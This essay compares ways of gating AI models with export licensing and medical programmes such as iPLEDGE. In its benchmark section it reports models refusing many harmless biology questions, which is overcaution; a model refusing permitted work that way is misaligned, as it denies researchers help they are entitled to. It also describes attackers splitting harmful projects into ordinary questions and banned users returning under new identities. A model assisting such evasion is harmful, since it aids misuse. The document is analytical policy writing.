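# Access control for AI: restricting who can reach models, training data and answers

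## What access control is, and what it adds to technical safeguards

Access control means restricting who may use something, how, and on what conditions. Locks, passwords and prescriptions are everyday examples. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers restrictions on who can reach a model, its training data, or particular answers it gives. Developers have mostly protected their models by building in limits or adding filters, which block certain requests no matter who makes them. Access control supplements these safeguards by checking who is making the request.

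The case for that check rests on dual-use requests, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this because a vaccine teaches the immune system to respond to such features. Someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system needs the same information. Both can type the same words, so a system that works only from the text has to treat them alike, and it will either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma.

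Turning the vaccine researcher away is an over-refusal, and answering the other person is an under-refusal. Under-refusals do more damage than you would expect from any single answer, because an attacker who would be refused if they asked outright how to help a virus evade immunity can break the project into ordinary questions and get an answer to each.

### How often models make each error

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 52 models answered risky biology questions and refused harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public and answer the other 144 for anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by the American company Anthropic, refused 96.4% of the risky questions, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the fewest of any model. DeepSeek-V3.1,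 a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download), refused 5.6% of the risky questions and almost none of the harmless ones.

The trade-off is not inevitable, because better filtering can reduce both errors without any information about the user. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky ones in May 2026 to 73.5% in July while still answering almost as many of the harmless ones. But 149 of the questions on the "refuse" list concern dual-use biology that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. A model should refuse those questions from a member of the public but answer them for a working virologist, so filtering by topic alone cannot be right for both.

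*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of topic by using protein-design tasks in sets of three. Each set kept the task the same and changed only the target, which was a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Nineteen models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. The models that refused most were not the best at separating hazardous prompts from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest on Youden's J, a measure that reaches 1 when a model refuses every hazardous prompt and no harmless one. It scored 0.787, although six other models refused more overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts. Even a perfect score would not resolve the dilemma, because one of the most hazardous tasks in the set is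 to design a molecule that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and a laboratory working on an antidote might need the same molecule.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that safeguards did little to keep novices from dual-use work on a computer, and that access to models raised their performance, often to the level of experts. It is less clear how much of this carries over to the laboratory. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial that tested whether models from mid-2025 helped novices carry out real laboratory protocols. It found no statistically significant benefit overall, but so few participants in either group completed the work that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

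### What technical safeguards know about the user

Developers have three main technical defences against misuse. Wybitul examines where each defence's information about the user comes from and how easily the user could have made it up.

Unlearning removes selected knowledge from a model after training. It applies to every user, so removing knowledge of viral surface proteins also removes it for vaccine researchers. Wybitul cites research showing that developers struggle to define the limits of a capability or remove it without side effects, and that many unlearning methods hide knowledge without erasing it.

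Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model also responds to context, but the user supplies that context, and anyone can claim to work on vaccines. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 prompts, varying the standing instruction that preceded each prompt. Depending on the wording, refusal rates shifted by at most 6.7 percentage points in Anthropic's two models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points in the three from other companies. Even a model that is less affected by wording has no more information about who is asking.

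Filters run outside the model and inspect requests and answers. Most are classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories such as permitted and restricted. They too depend on what the user chose to write. But outside information is easiest to add through a filter, because a developer can connect it to a register of verified users without changing the model.

Much research on safeguards aims to make them harder to trick, which is worthwhile but a separate problem. Even if nobody could fool a filter, the question about surface proteins would not contain enough information to determine how the filter should respond.

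Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports a similar view with evidence from the company's own records. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude models for biology that could also support weapons development. The company does not assert that any of them intended harm. One had built an atlas of venom peptides to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also contained starting points for paralysing agents. Another had Claude draft an entire grant application, in about an hour, on the genes that orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) use to disable immune defences. That knowledge is as useful for strengthening a virus as for weakening one. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, so the classifier did little to impede the toxin work, as intended. The company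 concluded that a classifier cannot allow the beneficial work and also prevent the harm in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to trusted users.

The cases also show the limits of access control. All five scientists had reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, so one form of access control had already failed. Knowing who somebody is also does not always reveal what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Checks on those individuals would have found sincere people with excellent credentials, so a provider would have needed to know about the institution.

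Access control can supply context that is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a post at a known institute or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. Wybitul, who proposes tying each sensitive category of answer to such a credential, points out that refusing legitimate users and answering malicious ones call for different reasoning. If a model already refuses a request, offering verification can only help legitimate users, who can still accept the refusal, provided the check is strict enough to keep out the people the refusal is meant to stop. If the model already answers, requiring verification inconveniences every honest user to hinder a few dishonest ones. Whether that is worth it depends on the field, and the case is much stronger for pathogen biology than for most.

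### Which part, in which way, to whom

The word "access" alone is too broad for writing rules. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break it into three choices: which aspect of a model a developer shares, in which style, and with which group. The aspects include the model's outputs, code, training data and weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. The style is what the recipient may do, such as sample answers, inspect the internals, or fine-tune the model (train it further on new material). The groups range from the developer's own staff to government institutes, outside auditors, academic researchers and the general public. A developer can let an auditor inspect the weights while the public only samples answers, or let a hospital fine-tune a model through an interface without giving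 it a copy.

People often describe models as lying on a spectrum from closed to open. Kembery and colleagues accept that this is better than a simple choice between the two, but warn that it suggests uses and risks grow steadily with each step, which they may not. Choices about access to different components are also not fully independent, since a user with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another.

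Access control can do harm by being too lax or too strict. Once a developer publishes weights, copies spread worldwide, nobody can recall them, and the developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what. A lax decision in one place therefore creates a risk everywhere. The harms of excessive caution are less visible. If outsiders cannot fine-tune a model, speakers of languages it handles badly cannot improve it, and safety researchers who need to look inside it cannot do their work. Kembery and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on the size of these harms and that much of the argument on every side is still theoretical.

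Developers can restrict access in three ways. They can decide who may hold a copy of the model or connect to it at all. They can keep hazardous material out of training or limit who may train on it. They can also restrict individual answers, so that two people using the same model get different replies to the same question. These methods can be combined. Marshall and colleagues would keep a very narrow band of potentially catastrophic knowledge out of training data and also refuse it to general users. They would open ordinary dual-use biology to verified researchers and answer everything else for everyone.

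### The life of a permission

Computer security has standard terms for granting and withdrawing access, and they also apply to AI. *Access Controls*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, distinguishes identification (a user states who they are), authentication (the provider verifies it) and authorisation (the provider checks that this user may do what they ask). People often confuse authentication with authorisation. A provider can confirm a virologist's name from her passport, but that isn't a reason to answer her questions about smallpox.

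The vaccine researcher might apply by giving her name, her employer and the purpose of her work. The provider would authenticate her, perhaps with an identity document and a message to her institute, and then decide what to authorise, such as answers on viral surface proteins for the length of one project. Two recommendations that RAND takes from OWASP, a software security project, apply to this decision. "Least privilege" means she gets only the access her work requires, and "deny by default" means she is refused anything the provider has not expressly granted.

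From then on, the provider's system logs her activity and checks her permission at every request, because an account can change hands after sign-up. Staff review the logs and periodically check whether she still needs access. The provider revokes her permission when the project ends, she leaves the institute, or her questions stop matching her stated purpose.

Revoking a customer's access keeps them out only if authentication can identify them when they return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that had been reselling Claude to virologists in regions Anthropic does not serve. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

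### From GPT-2 to structured access

Revoking access also requires that the provider still hold the model. This requirement was central to the early history of access control at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a much smaller model instead of the trained one because of concern over malicious uses. It worried that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule: a version with 124 million parameters (weights)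 in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The intervals gave OpenAI time to look for misuse at each size and everyone else time to prepare.

Meanwhile OpenAI shared its larger models with four research institutions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface for sampling text. This was vetted access on a very small scale, and each agreement took extensive negotiation. OpenAI reported that, through this access, researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the machine-written samples.

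It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums but no sign of anyone carrying it out, which helped persuade OpenAI to publish the full model. They acknowledged that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. An absence of misuse is also what one would expect whether the delay had worked or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

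OpenAI did not control how long the delay could last, either. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing a replica after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By the time OpenAI released its largest version, others had put out bigger models. A staged release can also fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

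When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and let customers use the model only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model, and the company could respond to misuse after release. It approved customers and uses, and before an application went live it reviewed how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It cut off access for harassment, spam and deception. The drawback was immediate, as tens of thousands of people applied to the academic access programme but OpenAI started with a very limited number of researchers.

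OpenAI (2024) later gave an example of what keeping its model weights private had made possible. With Microsoft, it had disrupted the work of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI. The reasoning is sound, although it comes from a company that sells access, and disrupting a group's use of one provider's models does not prove that the group gave up.

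*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a theory. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Shevlane proposes letting people use the model in limited ways without giving them the file. "Structured access" is a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a system and from modifying or rebuilding it to escape the restrictions.

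In Shevlane's view, sharing some information about a model and concealing the rest cannot limit people to good uses, because they will know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it as they please. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when, worried about offensive output, they published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. GPT-2 also fails to meet Shevlane's standard, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, useful or harmful, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. Shevlane gives GPT-3 as an early example of a model that does meet it.

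Controls on use can be software or procedural. A developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses can strip medical text from the training data, a software control that affects every user, including those who want help with a biology essay. Or it can vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis, a procedural control that leaves the model itself unchanged. Users who hold their own copies can soon get around both kinds, because they can retrain the model to remove the software controls or pass it to someone who was never vetted. Shevlane therefore adds controls on modification and reproduction. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, protects them against theft, and limits how many requests each user can send, so that nobody can collect enough answers to train an imitation.

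One objection is that access control concentrates power in the companies that run the servers. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say in how others use it. This reply depends on an outside body actually setting the rules. In 2026 *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, described the industry's current schemes for vetted users as a consolidation of what OpenAI began in 2019, with each company still setting its own tiers and no shared standard for who belongs in them.

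## How defence technology is gated

The United States has restricted who may receive military technology since the early Cold War. Its rules cover knowledge as well as hardware, so a company may need a government licence to show somebody a drawing or explain how a machine works. This makes export control similar to access control for AI, and its long history includes both successes and failures.

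### Two sets of rules

The US State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover "defence articles", such as missiles and fighter aircraft, and "technical data", the information needed to design, build, operate or repair them. These items appear on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items ranging from machine tools to microorganisms. Those that may need a licence appear on the Commerce Control List. Most other goods fall into a catch-all class called EAR99 and seldom need a licence.

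The State Department's export rules are much stricter than the Commerce Department's. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that a munitions licence names the product and the actual customer, while Commerce mostly sets broader restrictions by type of product and country. Commerce also considers whether foreign suppliers would supply the product instead. State does not have to, and it can block a sale it judges militarily unwise even when the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a company also cannot ask a court to overturn State's decision to put an item on its munitions list.

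The line between the two lists is partly a matter of convenience. The Boeing 707 carried airline passengers in the 1960s and 1970s, and its military versions served as tankers and spy planes. The US government knew that a buyer might convert one for military use, but allowed exports because the aircraft business depended on them.

The Commerce and State departments also determine a foreigner's nationality differently. Under the EAR, sharing technology with a foreigner counts as an export to the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the ITAR counts it as an export to every country where they have ever been a citizen or are now a permanent resident. Commerce would treat an Iranian who became a British citizen as British, while State would treat them as both British and Iranian.

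### Licensing one engineer

If an American chip company hires an Indian engineer on a work visa to help design an advanced circuit, it may need an export licence even though nothing will leave the United States. The Commerce Department rule *§ 734.13 Export* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is known as a "deemed export".

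A release can be as simple as a conversation or a look at the plans. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from an American national laboratory, also counts hands-on training with controlled equipment as a release. But the rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. So the company could let the engineer run a program without a licence but might still need one to show him the source code.

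The company first classifies what it plans to share. The circuit is a commercial product, so Commerce's list applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) give a similar example, in which electronic products fall under code 3A001, the machines that make them under 3B002 and the knowledge needed to develop them under 3E001. The 3 stands for electronics, and the letter shows whether the item is a product (A), production equipment (B) or technology (E).

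Next the company works out which country the engineer counts as belonging to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an older set of answers, cover several variations. If he has permanent residence in Britain, the release counts as an export to Britain. If he has an American green card or is a refugee with protected status, the company needs no deemed-export licence. If he used to work for an Indian organisation on the Entity List, Commerce's register of organisations that face extra restrictions, the company may still hire him under the ordinary rules. But if he is only on sabbatical from that organisation, sharing technology with him counts as sharing it with the organisation, and the company needs a licence even for technology it could freely share with other Indians.

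If the company would need a licence to send the technology to India, it needs one for the engineer. Each application covers one person and includes a passport, a visa, a work permit and a résumé that explains any gaps. The company must also state what the engineer will do with the technology, and the bureau warns that "for research purposes" is not enough. The bureau approves the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised people or be put to unauthorised uses, and the company accepts its conditions.

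Licence conditions can be very detailed. An earlier edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* limited employees to the minimum technology their role required. For example, a chip designer could not see anything more advanced than a specified generation of chips, or learn how to build the lithography machines that print them. The company also had to monitor his use of powerful computers to make sure it was only for his job. Under the 2024 guidelines, the employee promises in writing not to pass on the technology without getting any authorisation required, and the company reports every year on his visa and employment. The licence lapses if his visa or work permit lapses.

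The company generally has to keep its export records for five years so that investigators can reconstruct who received what. Wilful violations are crimes under both regimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, to four years. He had let graduate students from China and Iran work with technical data from an Air Force drone project.

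Commerce can also impose civil penalties without proving that a company was at fault or knew it was breaking the rules, so an honest mistake in classification can lead to a fine or a ban on exporting. A federal appeals court accepted this principle in 1993, in a case brought by Iran Air under an earlier export law. The rule is harsh on careful companies that make mistakes, but it stops companies from benefiting by not checking. Commerce can reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own violation and has a serious compliance programme.

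### Published work and technology control plans

The engineer's company would not need a licence to give him a textbook, because the Commerce Department's rules generally exempt published information. They also generally exempt "fundamental research", meaning science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, which includes much of what universities do. A laboratory can lose this exemption by accepting limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons, since its results are then no longer intended to be shared freely.

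A laboratory that does controlled work has to keep it away from colleagues who lack a licence, and it does this with a technology control plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in the plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

At a university, a professor might keep controlled drawings in a locked room and controlled files on a server that only named accounts can access. The export office would check each person's immigration status before adding them to the project. The professor would tell the team what they could discuss at open laboratory meetings, and somebody would regularly check that the account list still matched the list of approved people. When a new student arrived from abroad, the group would have to find uncontrolled work for her or wait for a licence.

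These plans put most of the daily work of access control on whoever holds the technology. That makes sense because, unlike a licensing officer in Washington, a professor knows who is in the laboratory. But the government then relies heavily on paperwork, and even a plan with excellent locks doesn't prevent someone from leaving a drawing on a bench.

### Clearance and need-to-know

Deemed-export rules depend heavily on nationality. An honest foreign engineer may have to wait for a licence, but the rules do not stop an American citizen who intends to sell secrets from learning them at work. The US government controls access differently for classified information, which it restricts because disclosure could damage national security.

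Reading a classified document generally requires a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know". For the clearance, investigators look into the person's background, including their finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. The government then decides whether to trust them with information up to a certain level: confidential, secret or top secret. Need-to-know is a separate decision about whether they require the particular information for an authorised government task. For example, an analyst with a top-secret clearance who studies Russian submarines has no right to read top-secret files on North Korean missiles.

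The need-to-know rule is an older form of the least-privilege principle in computer security. It limits what any one person can leak, including someone who passed the background check and later changed sides, but only if somebody enforces it. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a top-secret clearance and used it to read intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. Supervisors warned him about this in 2022, but he still had access in 2023, when investigators traced a large leak of documents about the war in Ukraine to him. The clearance process had failed to screen him out, but his unit could have limited the damage by cutting off his access after the warnings.

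### How encryption outgrew its controls

Encryption software was a difficult case for export controls in the 1990s because banks and armies both needed it and anybody could copy it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War nearly all its users were governments and armed forces, so all encryption went on the munitions list. By the 1990s businesses also needed it to protect online payments, but American intelligence agencies still wanted to read foreign communications.

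Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by its strength, which depends partly on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1992 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to speed up export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau say that an ordinary personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Such keys were little use to a company protecting its plans or personnel records, and a bank making a billion-dollar transfer needed encryption as strong as the military's.

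The export rules on encryption also weakened security inside the United States. A typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad. Producing a version with stronger encryption for Americans was expensive and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version to everyone, although no law limited the encryption Americans could use at home.

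Copying was harder to control. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy that used keys far longer than export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but the case ended without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan into a computer, and the government did not try to stop it.

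In November 1996 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, which set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient export rules. But the order kept much of the old strictness. It allowed Commerce to refuse a licence even if foreign companies sold an equivalent product, and it gave the Justice Department a vote in licensing decisions. Companies could export 56-bit encryption if they agreed to develop within two years a "key recovery" system, which would let a third party unlock messages. The government dropped that condition in 1998.

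Clinton's order also stated that officials must control encryption software because of what it does, regardless of any information it might convey. That distinction mattered because Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, was already suing the government on free-speech grounds. As a doctoral student, he had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department said he did, at first for his academic paper as well as the code.

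In May 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Two of the three judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, therefore applied even though the code could also control a computer. The judges also objected to the licensing process because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, could delay indefinitely by referring the application to the president, and did not have to defend their decision in court.

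The ruling never became a lasting precedent. The court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but according to Diffie and Landau the rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and argued that nothing was left to decide. Other federal courts had disagreed about whether exporting encryption code was mainly speech or mainly supplying a working tool.

The Bureau of Export Administration published new rules, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, in January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world, and widely sold "retail" products to foreign governments. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they emailed the government its address. Sales of other encryption products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the rules kept the restrictions on seven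 countries that the US considered sponsors of terrorism.

Foreign competition was one reason for the retreat. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that a growing number of foreign countries were developing encryption products. The survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the US, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The US Commerce Department's explanation, *Encryption Policy* (2000), emphasises market demand and the need to keep American exporters competitive after the European Union relaxed its controls.

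Diffie and Landau also credit the internet, open-source software, the free-speech challenge and the armed forces' wish to buy cheaper commercial products for the looser controls. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules, but the timing supports their view that political pressure mattered. The government announced its change of policy in September 1999, after a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees. By acting first, it avoided a law that would have limited its discretion.

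Diffie and Landau, who were critics of the controls, think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Intelligence agencies could benefit from slower adoption of encryption even if a determined adversary could get strong encryption elsewhere. Their equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, so they gained when most people did not encrypt anything. But slower adoption left ordinary users with worse security.

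### What carries over to AI

An AI company that vets its users could borrow from the engineer's licence. It could refuse to accept "research" as a statement of purpose and require a virologist's institute to control who uses her account, as a technology control plan does for a laboratory.

Penalties could also carry over to AI. A provider that had to pay whenever a dangerous answer reached the wrong person, even if it was not at fault, would check its users more carefully. It might also refuse many legitimate users, since a mistaken refusal would cost it much less than a penalty.

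Export licensing is much harder to copy at the scale of a chatbot. It works best with a small number of known recipients and transfers that can wait. In the 1999 fiscal year, the US government processed 1,749 licence applications for encryption, and a popular chatbot handles more requests than that every second. A provider can take weeks to vet a virologist, but it then has to decide almost instantly whether her permission covers each question. An attacker who splits a project into ordinary questions might never ask for anything that needs a licence.

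Physical goods are also easier to control because customs officers can stop a crate at the border, which nobody can do with published weights or published encryption code. But people need a copy of encryption software to use it, whereas they can use a hosted model without one. The failure to contain encryption is therefore weaker evidence about hosted models than about published weights.

Foreign availability is a problem for controls on both defence technology and AI. If an American AI company refuses a request, the user can try a more permissive Chinese model such as DeepSeek-V3.1. The restriction may still be worthwhile if the alternative is less capable, or if getting it to work takes skills the user lacks. But someone has to keep comparing the models, because a useful restriction may become pointless within months.

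The free-speech argument may be weaker for model weights than it was for Snuffle. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on people reading and writing source code to communicate ideas. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, so they are arguably closer to object code, on which the judges expressed no opinion. The judges' objections to vague criteria and unlimited delay could still matter if the government required a licence to publish a model. These questions became more pressing when the Commerce Department extended export controls to some model weights in 2025 and used its export powers against released models in June 2026. The First Amendment limits only the government, so a private company has more freedom to restrict its own model.

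## How medicines and medical devices are gated

Medical regulators control access for far more people than export licensing officers do. Americans fill millions of prescriptions a day, and most wait only minutes. The system can handle this volume quickly because no single office makes the whole decision.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first decides whether a company may sell a medicine. The company has to show, usually in clinical trials, that the medicine works for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. State boards license doctors and pharmacists. A doctor then decides whether a particular patient should have the medicine, and a pharmacist checks the prescription before handing over the medicine. Once the medicine is on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can add warnings, restrict the medicine further or withdraw its approval.

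Approval allows a company to sell a product, but a prescription requirement can still limit who may have it. Anyone can buy a 200-milligram ibuprofen tablet in an American supermarket, but an 800-milligram tablet requires a prescription. Doctors may also prescribe an approved medicine for a use the FDA never approved. For example, they use the acne drug isotretinoin to treat some cancers and inherited skin disorders, according to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023).

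The tests AI companies run on a new model before release resemble the approval of a new medicine or device. They help a company decide whether to release the model, but they can't show whether a particular virologist should get answers about smallpox.

### Controlled drugs and prescription devices

Some medicines attract people who want to misuse or resell them. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts such drugs into five schedules, based mainly on their potential for abuse and whether they have an accepted medical use. Doctors cannot prescribe Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, and researchers need a special registration to study them. Doctors can prescribe Schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone and fentanyl, but patients need a new prescription for each refill. Schedules III and IV allow up to five refills in six months. Schedule V has the lightest controls and includes cough medicines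 with a little codeine.

To prescribe controlled drugs, a doctor needs both a medical licence and a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which can revoke the registration. Nearly every state keeps a database of prescriptions for these drugs, so a pharmacist can see whether a patient has been collecting the same painkiller from several clinics. An AI company that sees only its own logs cannot tell when a user is spreading requests across several companies' models.

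The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what evidence a manufacturer needs before selling one. Whether the buyer needs a prescription depends separately on whether people can use the device safely without a professional's supervision. Condoms and daily-wear soft contact lenses are both in the middle risk class, but only the lenses need a prescription. Prescription requirements can also change, and since October 2022, American adults with mild or moderate hearing loss have been able to buy hearing aids without a prescription.

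### How iPLEDGE works

The FDA considers an ordinary prescription too weak a safeguard for a few medicines. A 2007 law lets it require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a drug-specific safety programme that the manufacturers pay for and run. The strictest programmes limit the drug to certified prescribers, certified pharmacies and enrolled patients.

The largest of these programs is iPLEDGE, which covers isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne that can cause life-threatening birth defects even when used briefly during pregnancy. In 2023, iPLEDGE had over 20,000 active prescribers and 50,000 pharmacies, and it enrolled more than 300,000 new patients a year.

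The FDA tried weaker measures first. When it approved isotretinoin in 1982, it relied on the label and on letters to doctors. In 1988 the manufacturer added patient education and consent forms, but a review in 2000 found that 36% of women of childbearing age had started treatment without a pregnancy test. The next programme, SMART, gave doctors yellow stickers to put on each prescription to show that they had counselled and tested the patient. Pharmacists could check for the sticker but could not confirm that the test had been done. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried a sticker, yet about 9% of the women who received a prescription with one said they had not had a test.

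iPLEDGE fully replaced the stickers in March 2006 with a central database that pharmacists must consult before handing over the drug. In a later presentation the FDA called it the first "access system" for isotretinoin, because only registered and qualified patients could get the drug.

Suppose a 25-year-old woman wants isotretinoin. Her doctor must already be certified by iPLEDGE, which involves reading a guide, agreeing to the rules and renewing every year. The doctor enrols her, records that she can become pregnant and explains the risks. Before treatment, she must have two negative pregnancy tests and either use two forms of contraception for a month or commit to abstinence. She answers questions to show she understands the danger. She and her doctor then separately enter her contraception into the system, which blocks the prescription if the main methods don't match.

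The pharmacist requests an authorisation number from iPLEDGE, which issues one only if the doctor is certified, the patient is enrolled and all that month's requirements are on record. The patient has seven days from her pregnancy test to collect the capsules. She gets at most 30 days' supply with no refills, so she has to repeat the test, the counselling and the questions every month. She also takes a pregnancy test at the end of treatment and another a month later.

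iPLEDGE, the US program that controls access to isotretinoin, imposes most of its checks on patients who can become pregnant, because the drug can cause severe birth defects. Men don't have to take pregnancy tests, use contraception or answer the program's questions. Permission also expires by default, so a patient who does nothing gets no more capsules.

### What iPLEDGE achieved and what it cost

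Pharmacies follow the procedure closely. Over five reporting periods between March 2017 and December 2021, the FDA found only 0.6 to 2 confirmed cases of pharmacies dispensing isotretinoin without authorisation per 10,000 authorised prescriptions. In each period, testing also caught 20 to 48 pregnancies before the patient started treatment.

Even so, iPLEDGE received reports of 182 to 189 pregnancies in each period, slightly under one for every 1,000 women who had received at least one authorisation. Most had conceived while taking the drug. Common reasons were not using two forms of contraception, not managing to stay abstinent, and contraception that failed. A pharmacist's check cannot prevent any of these. The chair of a 2011 advisory meeting concluded that "there will be failures no matter what you do" short of banning the drug.

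The FDA's rate is probably too low, because iPLEDGE counts only pregnancies that someone reports or that appear as a positive test in its system. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, a population study from Germany, estimated between 3.5 and 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users. It cites a similar American range of 3.3 to 6.5 for 1997 to 2017, drawn from side-effect reports, and a much lower French range of 0.32 to 0.95.

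Canada's pregnancy prevention programme is voluntary, unlike iPLEDGE in the United States. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces, which found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment. That is close to the higher American estimate, which may mean that compulsory checks add little, although the American figures include nine years before iPLEDGE and the researchers counted pregnancies differently.

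A comparison within one health system avoids some of these problems. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study of patients at Kaiser Permanente in California before and after iPLEDGE replaced the sticker programme. The study covered 9,912 courses of treatment and found 29 exposed pregnancies, about three per 1,000 courses. The review reports that the risk fell significantly under iPLEDGE, but *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* cites comparative data showing no significant improvement over the sticker programme. A study with only 29 events could miss anything but a large difference. The evidence therefore supports a modest benefit at best over the earlier programme, and is less informative about how iPLEDGE compares with having no programme.

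The drawbacks are easier to see. Prescriptions for isotretinoin declined after iPLEDGE began. Between 15% and 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed their first seven-day window to collect the drug, and then had to wait until 19 days after their last pregnancy test to take another. The FDA counted 12 pregnancies detected because of this waiting period since March 2017.

The database also created a single point of failure. In December 2021 iPLEDGE moved to a new contractor, which had trouble merging users' records. Many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and the call centre could not keep up, so a patient who met every safety requirement could still be unable to get the drug. A month later the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* updates still described interrupted treatment.

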